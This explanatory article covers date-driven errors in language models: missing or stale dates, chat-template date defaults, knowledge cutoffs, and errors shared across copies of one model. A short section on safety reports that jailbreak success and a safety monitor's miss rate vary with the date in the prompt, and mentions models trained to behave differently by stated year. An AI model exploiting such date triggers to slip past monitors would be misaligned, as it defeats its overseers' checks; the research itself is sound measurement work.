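# Reducing date-driven errors shared by many copies of a language model

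## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes about time

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It makes a date-driven error when it works from the wrong date, repeats a fact that has since changed, or lets a date in its input influence its answer to a question that has nothing to do with dates. Companies run thousands or millions of identical copies of a model at once. A model's fleet is all the copies of it running at the same time, whoever is using them. Because the copies are identical, when one has the year wrong, the others probably do too.

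Developers' five main remedies are stating today's date, disclosing when the training data ends, training the model to be suitably unsure about the present, letting it search the web, and refreshing what it knows. Each can prevent errors but can also introduce a new one into every copy at once. So it helps to distinguish how often a copy is wrong from how often the copies are wrong together.

### Training, the cutoff and the missing clock

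In pre-training, an optimisation procedure adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using sample instructions and preferences among answers, so that the model does what users ask. The weights don't change after training ends, so they contain no information about later events.

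A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff a developer reports can differ from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model shows knowledge of a given subject. Developers seldom move a model's cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that training a large model further is often impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model learned earlier. A model therefore keeps answering from the same increasingly dated training data until its developer releases a successor.

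Serving more users means loading the same file of weights onto more machines. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a statement reposted by Simon Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file and that the file had not changed since launch.

A running language model has no internal clock. It "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026), so two messages sent a minute apart look the same to it as two sent a month apart, unless the surrounding software adds timestamps to the text. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects agents, which are models that act through software tools. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, varied the gap before the user's last question, and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer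 from what it had. Without timestamps, the models matched people's judgments about as well as guessing would. With timestamps, the best model still scored under 65%, where guessing scores 50%.

The operator of a service usually supplies the date in the system prompt, text placed before the user's request. According to the version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* that covered Claude Opus 4.7, the company's website and mobile apps used this prompt to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to that prompt did not apply to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products, so developers using the API could not rely on it for the date. For many open models, the code that formats a request before the model receives it, called the chat template, reads the computer's clock and inserts the date automatically.

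A model that isn't given the date falls back on its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year an instruction-tuned model assumes is within one year of the end of its post-training data. Before fine-tuning, the open model OLMo2 gave answers spread over several years when asked for the current year in ten different wordings. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten. If copies of such a model were still in use in 2026 with no date in their prompts, every copy would be three years behind.

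### Staleness and date sensitivity

Staleness is error caused by treating a fact that was once true as still true. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They asked Llama 2, a Meta model with training data up to September 2022, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, but the governor that year was Josh Shapiro.

The year in that question might alert a user to the risk of an outdated answer, but questions often contain no such hint. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on outdated, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at that value in February 2024. Its answer expressed no uncertainty. Models in everyday use also have outdated knowledge. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude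 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump is president because, as Willison explains, the model would otherwise deny it. The company dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

A model is date-sensitive when changing the date it is given or assumes changes its answers or actions. Some date sensitivity is desirable, since the answer to "how old is this contract?" should change from one day to the next. But dates also change answers that don't depend on them. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) asked the small model Llama-3.2-3B to find the zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂, an arithmetic that contains only 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is x = 1. When the hidden part of the prompt contained "10 February 2025", the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2, failed to reduce the 2 to 0, and reported that there are no zeros. When only the date was changed, to "12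 February 2025", the model answered correctly.

Across six models and four standard tests, replacing one date in 2024–2026 with another changed whether the model answered correctly on a median 6.6% of items. Moving the date by one day did so on 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of requests a machine processes together. The effect therefore looks more like a general sensitivity to irrelevant details than something specific to dates. But unlike other such details, the date changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

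Average scores mostly hide the effect because roughly as many answers become wrong as become right. Zahran and colleagues saw accuracy move by a median of only 2.3 points. But in *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models under every date of 2024 and found gaps of up to 14 points between a model's best and worst dates on school mathematics problems. They found no dates that were good across models. On multiple-choice questions, a given date moved two different models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as chance would predict.

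Different models react to a date in unrelated ways, but copies of one model can all make the same mistakes. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date and all other settings and had the model always take its most probable next token, reruns reproduced each answer byte for byte. Copies run that way on the same day would miss the same items. Commercial services usually add some randomness to the choice of token, which makes the copies' mistakes less alike but does not make them independent.

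### An invented example: ten thousand agents and one wrong year

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each managing one customer's archive, and tells them to delete records "more than a year old". It is 1 October 2026, but the agents aren't given the date, and they all assume it is 1 October 2025.

The agents should delete everything created before 1 October 2025, but they subtract a year from the date they assume and use 1 October 2024 as the cutoff.

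| Record created | Real age | Age the agent calculates | Correct action | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year 7 months | delete | deletes |
| 1 March 2025 | 1 year 7 months | 7 months | delete | **keeps** |
| 1 March 2026 | 7 months | minus 5 months | keep | keeps |

Suppose each archive has taken in 100 records a month for three years, so it holds 3,600. An agent should delete 2,400 of them, but it deletes only 1,200 and wrongly keeps the 1,200 that are between one and two years old. Across the fleet, 12 million records remain that the company meant to erase.

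If the agents follow the instruction literally, none of them deletes anything it should have kept, but only because they happen to assume a date that is too early. If they assumed 1 October 2027 instead, they would delete everything created before 1 October 2026, which is the whole archive. The records in the last row of the table are also at risk, because their dates are later than the date the agent assumes. An agent that treats future dates as a sign of corruption, and deletes corrupted data, would destroy the newest and most useful third of the archive.

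Now suppose the company has a second copy of the model review the list before any deletion. The reviewer has the same weights and isn't given the date either. It also assumes 1 October 2025, calculates the same threshold and approves the list. It could catch a slip, such as a record the first agent misread, but it has no independent way to catch the wrong year, because both copies reason correctly from the same false assumption about the date.

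Asking the reviewer how sure it is would probably not help much. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several methods that look for signs of uncertainty or falsehood in a model could pick out facts that had changed since training. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those tests concerned stale facts rather than an assumed date, but the obstacle looks similar, because the outdated answer comes out as fluently as a correct one. The company would do better to use a source outside the model, such as a server clock or an employee who can check a calendar. The records dated 2026 in the archive are also a clue, but the first agent had them too.

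### Being wrong and being wrong together

The error rate is the share of cases a copy gets wrong. Error correlation measures how strongly two copies tend to get the same cases wrong. Either can change without the other changing.

Two more invented fleets of 10,000 agents both have an error rate of 10%. In the first, each agent independently has a one-in-ten chance of using the wrong year on any given day. About 1,000 agents are wrong on a typical day, rarely more than 1,100, and anyone who compares their work with that of the other 9,000 will notice. In the second, all the agents take the date from one shared source that is right nine days out of ten. When the source is wrong, all 10,000 agents make the same mistake, and comparing their work doesn't expose it because they agree. Both fleets make the same number of mistakes in the long run, but the second has a much worse worst day, and a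 majority vote or a second opinion from another agent helps only in the first.

To put a number on this, score each case 1 if a copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *p* be the error rate and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the scores of two copies. The chance that both are wrong on the same case is then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Two copies that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if their errors are independent (ρ = 0). If their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), they fail together 10% of the time, because whenever one fails, the other does too.

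A fleet of *n* copies therefore supplies less independent evidence than its size suggests. The effective number of independent copies is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where *n* is the actual number of copies and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for respondents who resemble their neighbours, and the reasoning is short. The average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (*n*−1)ρ. Then *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent copies whose average would be just as noisy.

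Dividing the top and bottom by *n* shows what happens in a large fleet:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\rho}\quad\text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

As long as ρ is above zero, there is a limit to how many independent copies a fleet can be equivalent to, however large it grows. At ρ = 0.5, that limit is two. Relatively few copies are enough to get close to the limit. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to repeated runs of one model on school mathematics problems, and 32 runs reached 96–98% of the limit.

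The software draws each run separately, but Yu and colleagues explain that the runs correlate because they share the model's competence on each problem. Suppose every copy has a 95% chance of solving each problem in the easy half of a test and a 5% chance in the hard half. The correlation ρ is then 0.81, even though no copy influences another, because the copies tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. A missing date correlates the runs in the same way, by making date-dependent tasks the hard half.

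### Ten agents worth 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for copies of the same model. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer proves right, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability that it will. The case for trusting that price assumes that traders make independent errors. AI agents have begun to trade on real prediction markets, so the researchers simulated a market in which every trader was an AI agent.

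The main market had ten agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Each trial used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The agents traded one after another for three rounds. Each agent saw the current price and bet only if its stated confidence was higher. The ten agents' errors correlated at 0.70, and pooling their bets did not improve accuracy. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

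Agents in a market can influence one another through the price, so separate runs without a market give a cleaner comparison. There the authors used four models of similar size from different developers:

| Pairs compared | Error correlation ρ | Ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.68 | about 1.4 independent forecasters |
| Different models | 0.40 | about 2.2 independent forecasters |

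The same-model figure is an average over a wide range, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Mixing models helped, but the effective number for ten agents was still only 2.2, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a panel drawn from seven model families. Increasing the number of agents in the market from 5 to 40 left the effective number between 1.4 and 1.5. Making each agent's output more random lowered the correlation, but the effective number never passed 1.72 at settings that left accuracy intact. Assigning the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, raised the effective number to about 2.

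Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, the part of post-training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and reinforce the one that people or a grading model preferred. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after that step. In the version with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, while the error correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The error rate of a single copy therefore fell by about a third, but according to the formula for two copies failing together, the chance that both were wrong fell only from roughly 20% to 18%.

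These results come from a simulated forecasting market in which the errors were wrong answers to quiz questions. The study did not measure date errors or forecasts of real events. The paper acknowledges that a test built on common misconceptions may inflate the correlation, and that the formula assumes every pair of agents is equally correlated. The figure of 1.4 should not be assumed to hold for date errors. The true figure may well be lower for a fleet with no date in its prompt, since OLMo2 produced the same year under all ten wordings, but that is a guess from one model family.

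### Two questions for every remedy

A remedy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the company with the archives had put the correct date into every agent's instructions, the agents would have deleted the 12 million records as intended. But if the server that supplied the date had been a year fast, the same line of text would have led them to empty 10,000 archives in an afternoon. Each remedy should therefore be assessed on whether it lowers the error rate and whether it adds an input, or makes a change, that all the copies share.

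## Putting today's date in the prompt

The easiest way to correct a model that has the year wrong is date injection, which means placing the current date in the text the model receives before the user's request. It adds a few tokens, requires no training and usually gets the model to name the right year. But it doesn't change some of the behaviour the model learned in training, and it makes every copy depend on the source of the date.

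### From the server clock to the answer

Several pieces of software handle the date before a model receives it. When a request comes in, a program reads the time from the server's operating system, converts it to a calendar date in some time zone, and writes that date as text. Either the chat template or the provider's hidden system prompt then places the text above the user's message. The model usually has nothing to check the date against.

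In Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, the system prompt opens with the lines "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024", followed by the developer's instructions. The template for gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, adds a similar heading with a cutoff of June 2024 and the current date.

Llama 3.1's template never reads the system clock. Zahran and colleagues found that it inserts 26 July 2024 unless the calling software supplies another date. Llama 3.2's template uses the caller's date if there is one and otherwise reads the clock, but if it finds no clock function, it also inserts 26 July 2024. Older versions of Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, lack that function, so a developer who uses one without supplying a date sends Llama 3.2 a date two months before the model's release.

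The gpt-oss template, by contrast, has no fallback date. In *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, a revision on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the template joins the words "Current date:" directly to the clock function's output, so a missing function should cause an error. Some users of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, had a similar problem when their software lacked the date function that Ollama's own gpt-oss template called, and the model wouldn't run. An operator notices that failure at once, whereas a date from two years ago produces no error message.

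When a model runs on a provider's servers, the developer may not be able to see whether the prompt contains a date. Qwen3's standard template has no date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They left the system prompt empty, allowed no tools or internet access, and asked for the date. The model answered 10 July 2026, which means the provider had added the date. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reported that GPT-5.4 also receives the date in a system prompt that accompanies every API request.

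A developer can also remove the date by accident. IBM's Granite 3.3 and Mistral's Small 24B include the date in a default system message, and any system message the developer writes replaces the whole default. A company that adds "You are a polite support agent" therefore deletes the date from every copy it runs, and those copies go back to assuming the year from their training.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

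Suppose the right date does arrive. van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford, tested whether it changes anything beyond the model's answer to "what year is it?". They measured a model's current year in two ways. The stated year is the average of its answers to ten requests such as "As of today, what is the year?". To find the implied year, they gave the model fragments such as "In 1960 there" and looked at which verb it was most likely to write next. After a year in the past, the model should favour "was" or "were". After a later one, it should favour "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first year *y* at which the balance tips:

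$$\text{implied year} = \min\{\,y : P(\text{was, were} \mid y) < P(\text{is, are, will} \mid y)\,\}.$$

A model that continues "In 2022 there" with "was" and "In 2023 there" with "will" has an implied year of 2023.

The implied year comes from pre-training. Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, it was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. In the small open model OLMo2-1B, it jumped from 2021 to 2023 when training moved to a second collection of text. A simple count of which tenses followed which years in the two collections showed a similar jump.

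The stated year comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B gave years with a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings of the question. After fine-tuning, it gave 2023 every time. When it was fine-tuned without the examples containing a number of 1000 or more, it gave 2021 for all nine wordings that produced a year. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree, and the years in the data determined which year they agreed on. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a whole fleet give the same wrong year, even if the data never mentions a year.

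The researchers then tried to move both the stated year and the implied year at once. For the prompting test, they wrote "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They tested one version of OLMo2-1B with ordinary fine-tuning and another whose fine-tuning included "The current year is 2023" in system prompts. For the fine-tuning test, they added a fixed number to all the years in the fine-tuning data, producing eight models with targets from 1988 to 2223. For the weight-editing test, they directly altered a small part of the network, using a different kind of edit for each of the two years.

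| Method, on OLMo2-1B | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Date in prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | right for 50.7% of 351 targets | right for 1.4% |
| Date in prompt, fine-tuned on dated prompts | right for 94.6% of 351 targets | right for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | within one year for 8 of 8 targets | right for 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | right for 8 of 8 | right for 0 of 8 |
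| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | right for 0 of 8 | within six years for 8 of 8 |

No method shifted both the stated year and the year implied by verb tense. Practice with dated prompts cut the average miss in the stated year from 6.8 years to less than half a year, but had almost no effect on verb tense. In the models trained on shifted years, the stated year was accurate, but the implied year was 2020 for the model with a target of 1988 and 2022 for the one with a target of 2223.

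This appears to be because the two years depend on different parts of the network. In the larger OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal state, at the last token of the year, that controlled tense. When they copied its value from a run with one year in the prompt into a run with another, the verb usually changed to match. They found nothing similar for the stated year. When they disabled parts of the network in turn, the parts that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question.

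Larger and newer models didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested prompting alone on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Qwen3.5-27B did best, stating all 351 years correctly, but its implied year was right for only 53.3% of them. The 4-billion and 9-billion-weight Qwen models also stated every year correctly, but their implied years were right about 1% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better. Gemma's 27-billion-weight model stated the right year for 29.6% of targets, compared with 98.6% for the 12-billion-weight model.

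### How much the implied year matters

The 1.7% figure, which is 6 of the 351 targets, makes date injection look worse than it is. OLMo2-1B's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever date the prompt contained, so it could match at most 12 targets. Most of the others, such as 1900 or 2250, are dates that no working server would send. The year 2029 is six years after the model's training data ends, a realistic age for a model still in service, and when the prompt gave that year, both versions had an implied year of exactly 2029. The effect isn't smooth, though, since a prompt with 2041 produced an implied year of 2024.

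The tense test also doesn't measure practical reasoning, such as working out whether a contract has expired or which records are more than a year old. A model could write "in 2025 there will be" and still subtract correctly, because the date it needs is in the prompt. Tense also isn't a guide to what a model knows. Before fine-tuning, the verb tenses used by two OLMo2 models placed the end of their training data at about the right year. But when van Adrichem and colleagues asked them about 18 things that change regularly, such as the latest Nobel laureates and the British prime minister, the models gave an up-to-date answer 4% of the time and an older one 81%.

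The test shows that a date line doesn't affect everything in the model that depends on the year, and whatever it leaves unaffected is the same in every copy. Errors seem most likely when nothing in the task prompts the model to use the date line, for example when it summarises a document and describes a conference from last spring as upcoming. This is a guess, since the study didn't test such tasks.

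### Dates that change unrelated answers

Adding the date to a prompt can also change unrelated answers, as the previous section described. The two studies behind that finding used different methods, and their main figures aren't comparable.

| | Zahran and colleagues | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six open models, 3–24 billion weights | nine open models, 4–120 billion weights, and GPT-5.1 |
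| Tasks | exam questions, school maths, formatting instructions, short programs | exam and science questions, school maths, short programs, translation |
| Dates | nine dates in 2024–2026, in every pairing | all of 2024 (one week of December 2025 for GPT-5.1) |
| Measure | items that switch between right and wrong | gap between the best and worst dates |
| Typical result | 6.6% of items | 2.5 points on multiple choice, 4.8 on programs, 7.8 on maths |
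| Range | from 2.7% for Mistral to 15.9% for SmolLM3 | up to 14.4 points, for gpt-oss-120B on maths |

Both groups got identical results when they reran the open models with the date fixed, so the variation they report comes from the date. They disagree about how its effect compares with that of other trivial changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and calculated the standard deviation of its accuracy as a percentage of the average. This was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes, 0.52% across levels of numerical precision and 0.48% across types of graphics processor. They conclude that the date matters more than these technical settings. But reordering the answer options gave 0.75%, and rewording the system prompt gave 0.78%. Zahran and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the date by one day was no more disruptive than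 changing the batch size.

The double-digit gaps come from comparing the best and worst dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a standard deviation of 0.78% is about half a point of accuracy, while the gap between the best and worst days of the year was 2.1 points. On the maths test, eight of the nine published gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about a tenth of its 1,319 questions. In a sample of that size, a 14-point gap is about 19 questions. Zahran and colleagues found a still larger gap when they searched for the two plausible dates with the most different scores. On a test of formatting instructions, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 49% under one date and 73% under another. At least part of that variation arose because the model failed to reach a final answer more often under some dates.

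The result for GPT-5.1 is weaker evidence because some other change on OpenAI's servers from one day to the next could explain it. The model's scores on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, moved by up to 4 points over a week, or about eight questions. The researchers ran every test twice a day and got the same score both times, which rules out ordinary randomness.

The answers that change with the date are mostly ones the model was close to undecided on. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. Asking it to reason step by step increased the effect, because a small early difference in wording can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Adding five worked examples to the prompt only reduced the average gap across models from 2.5 points to 2.3.

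The date does differ from these other details in that all copies in a fleet share it, so it changes their answers together. Batch sizes vary from server to server and from minute to minute, so they scatter the copies' mistakes. Suppose every copy of a model answers the same thousand routine questions each day. At the median one-day figure of 4.3%, about 43 answers would change between right and wrong overnight in every copy with the same settings, while the total score hardly moved. It is unclear how much of this shared change would remain in a busy commercial service, because an answer that can change with the date can often change with the batch too.

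When the date in the prompt changes at midnight, the output may shift more on some days than on others. The month accounted for about half of the variation in how far a date shifted the output of the two Llama models, while the year accounted for nearly all of it for Mistral. The output of Mistral copies might therefore change more on 1 January than on 2 January, though Zahran and colleagues didn't test those two days.

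### Safety behaviour that varies by date

Zahran and colleagues also took 786 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) that had all worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date, and retested them under eight other dates in 2024–2026. Between 68% and 85% still worked on any given date, and more than half failed on at least one. Part of that decline comes from selection, since a set of prompts chosen because they succeeded can only lose members. An operator would worry more about a prompt that fails in testing but succeeds on a later date, which the experiment couldn't detect. In a separate test of harmless requests, no plausible date made a statistically detectable difference to how often any of the six models refused them.

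The date also affected a safety monitor, a small classifier that read Llama-3.2-3B's internal state and flagged harmful requests. The monitor missed 2.4% of harmful requests when the prompt gave the date used in the monitor's training data. It missed between 3.7% and 4.4% under eight dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, chosen because they shifted the model's output most. If an operator ran this monitor over a whole fleet, its miss rate could rise everywhere at once and fall again a few weeks later. Researchers have also deliberately trained models whose behaviour changes with the stated year.

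### Published results rarely include the date

Anyone choosing a model by its test scores would want to know which date was in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues screened 69 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 that named Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss. In 16, the researchers had run a model whose template inserts the current date. None of these 16 papers stated that date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor and 10 gave the setting for randomness. For three of them, the released code contained a fixed date that the paper didn't mention.

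None of eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards sets a fixed date by default. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, tested Llama-3.2-3B on 27 September 2024 with prompts that contained the template's fallback date of 26 July.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and publishing it with the score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the template where possible, since scores without a date fell within the range they saw across dates. Both proposals make tests easier to repeat, but neither shows how a deployed fleet will perform, because a live service needs the real date, which changes daily. A company testing a model for deployment would learn more by running the test with several of the dates on which it expects to use the model and checking the answers that change.

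### When every copy gets the wrong date

When a model isn't given today's date, its errors about the date come from its training. If an operator puts the date in the prompt, errors come from the source of that date instead, and the number of copies that are wrong together depends on how many use the same source.

The most obvious fault is a wrong clock. Many computers count time in seconds from 1 January 1970, so a machine that has lost its settings may report that date. Zahran and colleagues tested that date and 1 January 2000. Scores changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 points across their models and tasks, no more than with random dates. General test scores would therefore hardly reveal a clock that is 56 years slow, even though every copy using it would get every age and deadline wrong. Some models reject implausible dates, but ordinary code can catch this fault more reliably, because any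 date before the model's release must be wrong. Detecting a clock that is one year fast requires comparing it with a second, independent clock.

A default date fixed in the chat template can affect more copies than a bad clock, because it reaches every company that uses the template. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion of a Llama model on Hugging Face, one user wrote that the prompt still gave "26 Jul 2024" as today's date in November. Another user, yuchenlin, had asked in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* whether Meta really intended to add such lines to every system prompt. The error grows by a day every day, so agents that received this date in October 2026 would have been more than two years behind. In the previous section's invented archives, which went back three years, they would have judged no records to be more than a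 year old and deleted nothing.

In a long session, a date that was correct at the start can become wrong. OpenAI's sample code for gpt-oss has the developer pass a "conversation start date" when building the system prompt. That works for a ten-minute chat, but an agent that starts on Monday and is still working on Thursday will keep using Monday's date unless something updates it. These errors are less correlated than those from a bad clock, because copies that started on different days have different wrong dates. Reading the clock again at every turn keeps the date current, but the model could then take "tomorrow" in a message from Monday to mean Friday. Timestamps on individual messages would avoid that.

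Time-zone errors affect particular regions at particular hours. Servers often run on UTC, the international reference time. In summer, UTC passes midnight at 5 p.m. in Los Angeles, so for the last seven hours of the day every copy that uses UTC gives Californian users tomorrow's date. In Tokyo, UTC is a day behind from midnight until 9 a.m. An operator who tests the service at noon in either city will see nothing wrong. Software can get the local time zone from the user's browser, but not every request comes from a browser. Open WebUI's *temporal awareness*, a help page for a chat interface that people run on their own servers, warns that requests from other programs arrive with the time-zone placeholder unfilled.

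A date injected by the provider can also override one set by the developer. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes testing a scheduling agent on search results saved from a single day, which required a fixed date. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026 and then asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date OpenAI had injected. Its reply cited a conflict between the developer's instruction and the system message, stated that it was following the system message, and reported high confidence.

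The post describes one try per model, and Google may not have injected a date, in which case its models had no conflict to resolve. In normal use, the developer's date and the provider's will usually match. But a developer might supply the user's local date while the provider supplies the date in UTC. For users in California, the two would differ every evening, and every copy of a model that gives priority to the provider's date would use the wrong one. Letting developers replace the provider's date, as the post's author requested, would prevent this.

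### A clock the model can query

An operator can also give the model a tool that returns the current time. Open WebUI supports both approaches. It can replace placeholders in a prompt with the date, and it offers a tool that returns the date and exact time in UTC. A second tool subtracts a number of days, weeks, months or years from the present, so the model doesn't have to do that arithmetic. This tool can't calculate future dates, so the model still has to work out a date such as "90 days from today" itself.

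A clock tool suits long sessions because each call returns the current time. It should also affect unrelated answers less than a date in the prompt would, because the date enters a conversation only when the model calls the tool. The tool's description appears in every prompt, but it stays the same from day to day.

A clock tool only helps if the model recognises when it needs the time. A question such as "is this certificate still valid?" doesn't mention today's date, so a model that assumes a year may answer without checking. Copies of the same model will tend to skip the check on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues got poor results from agents deciding whether to look something up again, even with timestamps in view, which suggests that skipped checks could be common. A tool that reads the same server clock as the template also won't help if that clock is wrong.

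Using both makes sense for most services. An injected date gives roughly the right day to a copy that never calls the tool, and the tool provides the exact time when a task needs it or a session runs long. Where a mistake would be serious, ordinary code should do the calculation. In the archive example, the database could calculate the deletion threshold from its own clock and stop if a second clock disagreed, so the agents would never need the current year.

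## Telling models and users where the training data ends

A model or its user needs both today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff to work out how much time the training data doesn't cover. Developers disclose the cutoff in documentation for programmers who build on the model, in the model's prompt, and in warnings to users.

Documenting a model's training cutoff mainly helps programmers avoid choosing the wrong model. A programmer who reads that a model's data ends in 2024 can pick another one for questions about 2026 tax rules, or add a search tool. Stating the cutoff in the prompt helps while the model is answering. It can stop the model from presenting an old fact as current, or from denying that an event happened because it isn't in the training data. But every copy receives the same prompt, so a wrong date can cause the same error in all of them.

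Warning users about the training cutoff does not change the model's answers. It helps only users who remember the warning and realise that their question depends on recent events. But users who do check an answer will use different sources, so they can catch a mistake that a second copy of the model would repeat.

### Three dates for one model

Anthropic's documents give different cutoffs for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. The model's system prompt, published in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), puts the cutoff at the end of January 2025. Anthropic's developer documentation lists February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and July 2025 as the "training data cutoff". Its help page for users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only the July date.

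February and July are both correct because they mark different cutoffs. The training-data cutoff is the latest date of any text the model could have read. Researchers who test a trading strategy on past prices need that date, because a model that has already read how the market moved will seem better at forecasting than it is. Someone who wants a dependable answer needs the reliable cutoff, which is earlier because the training data covers its last months thinly. People keep writing about an event for years, and for events in those months the model has seen only the earliest of that writing.

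So the help page gives users the less useful date. It warns that models may not know about later events, but a user asking about something from May 2025 would see no reason for caution. The earlier date also fits the one outside measurement. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests how recent a model's financial knowledge is, put Haiku 4.5's boundary at February 2025.

Even the January date may be too late for some facts. In the same prompt, Anthropic adds that Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025. Both events precede the stated cutoff, so Anthropic apparently didn't want to rely on the model's memory of them.

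### Old text in new crawls

A single cutoff date is a poor summary of a model's training data because the model's knowledge of different sources ends at different times. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that most closely matches what the model learned. In their example, someone asks for tax advice from a model whose reported cutoff is 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

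Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where *P* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Text that resembles the training data scores lower.

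The researchers collected 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

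Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, best predicted versions of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. A developer who relied on the 2023 date would have been wrong by more than three years.

To find out why, the team searched the training data for passages resembling the articles and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl saves whatever is online at the time, including old copies of articles on other websites, so a crawl from 2023 contained many versions going back as far as 2016. The makers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but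 the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

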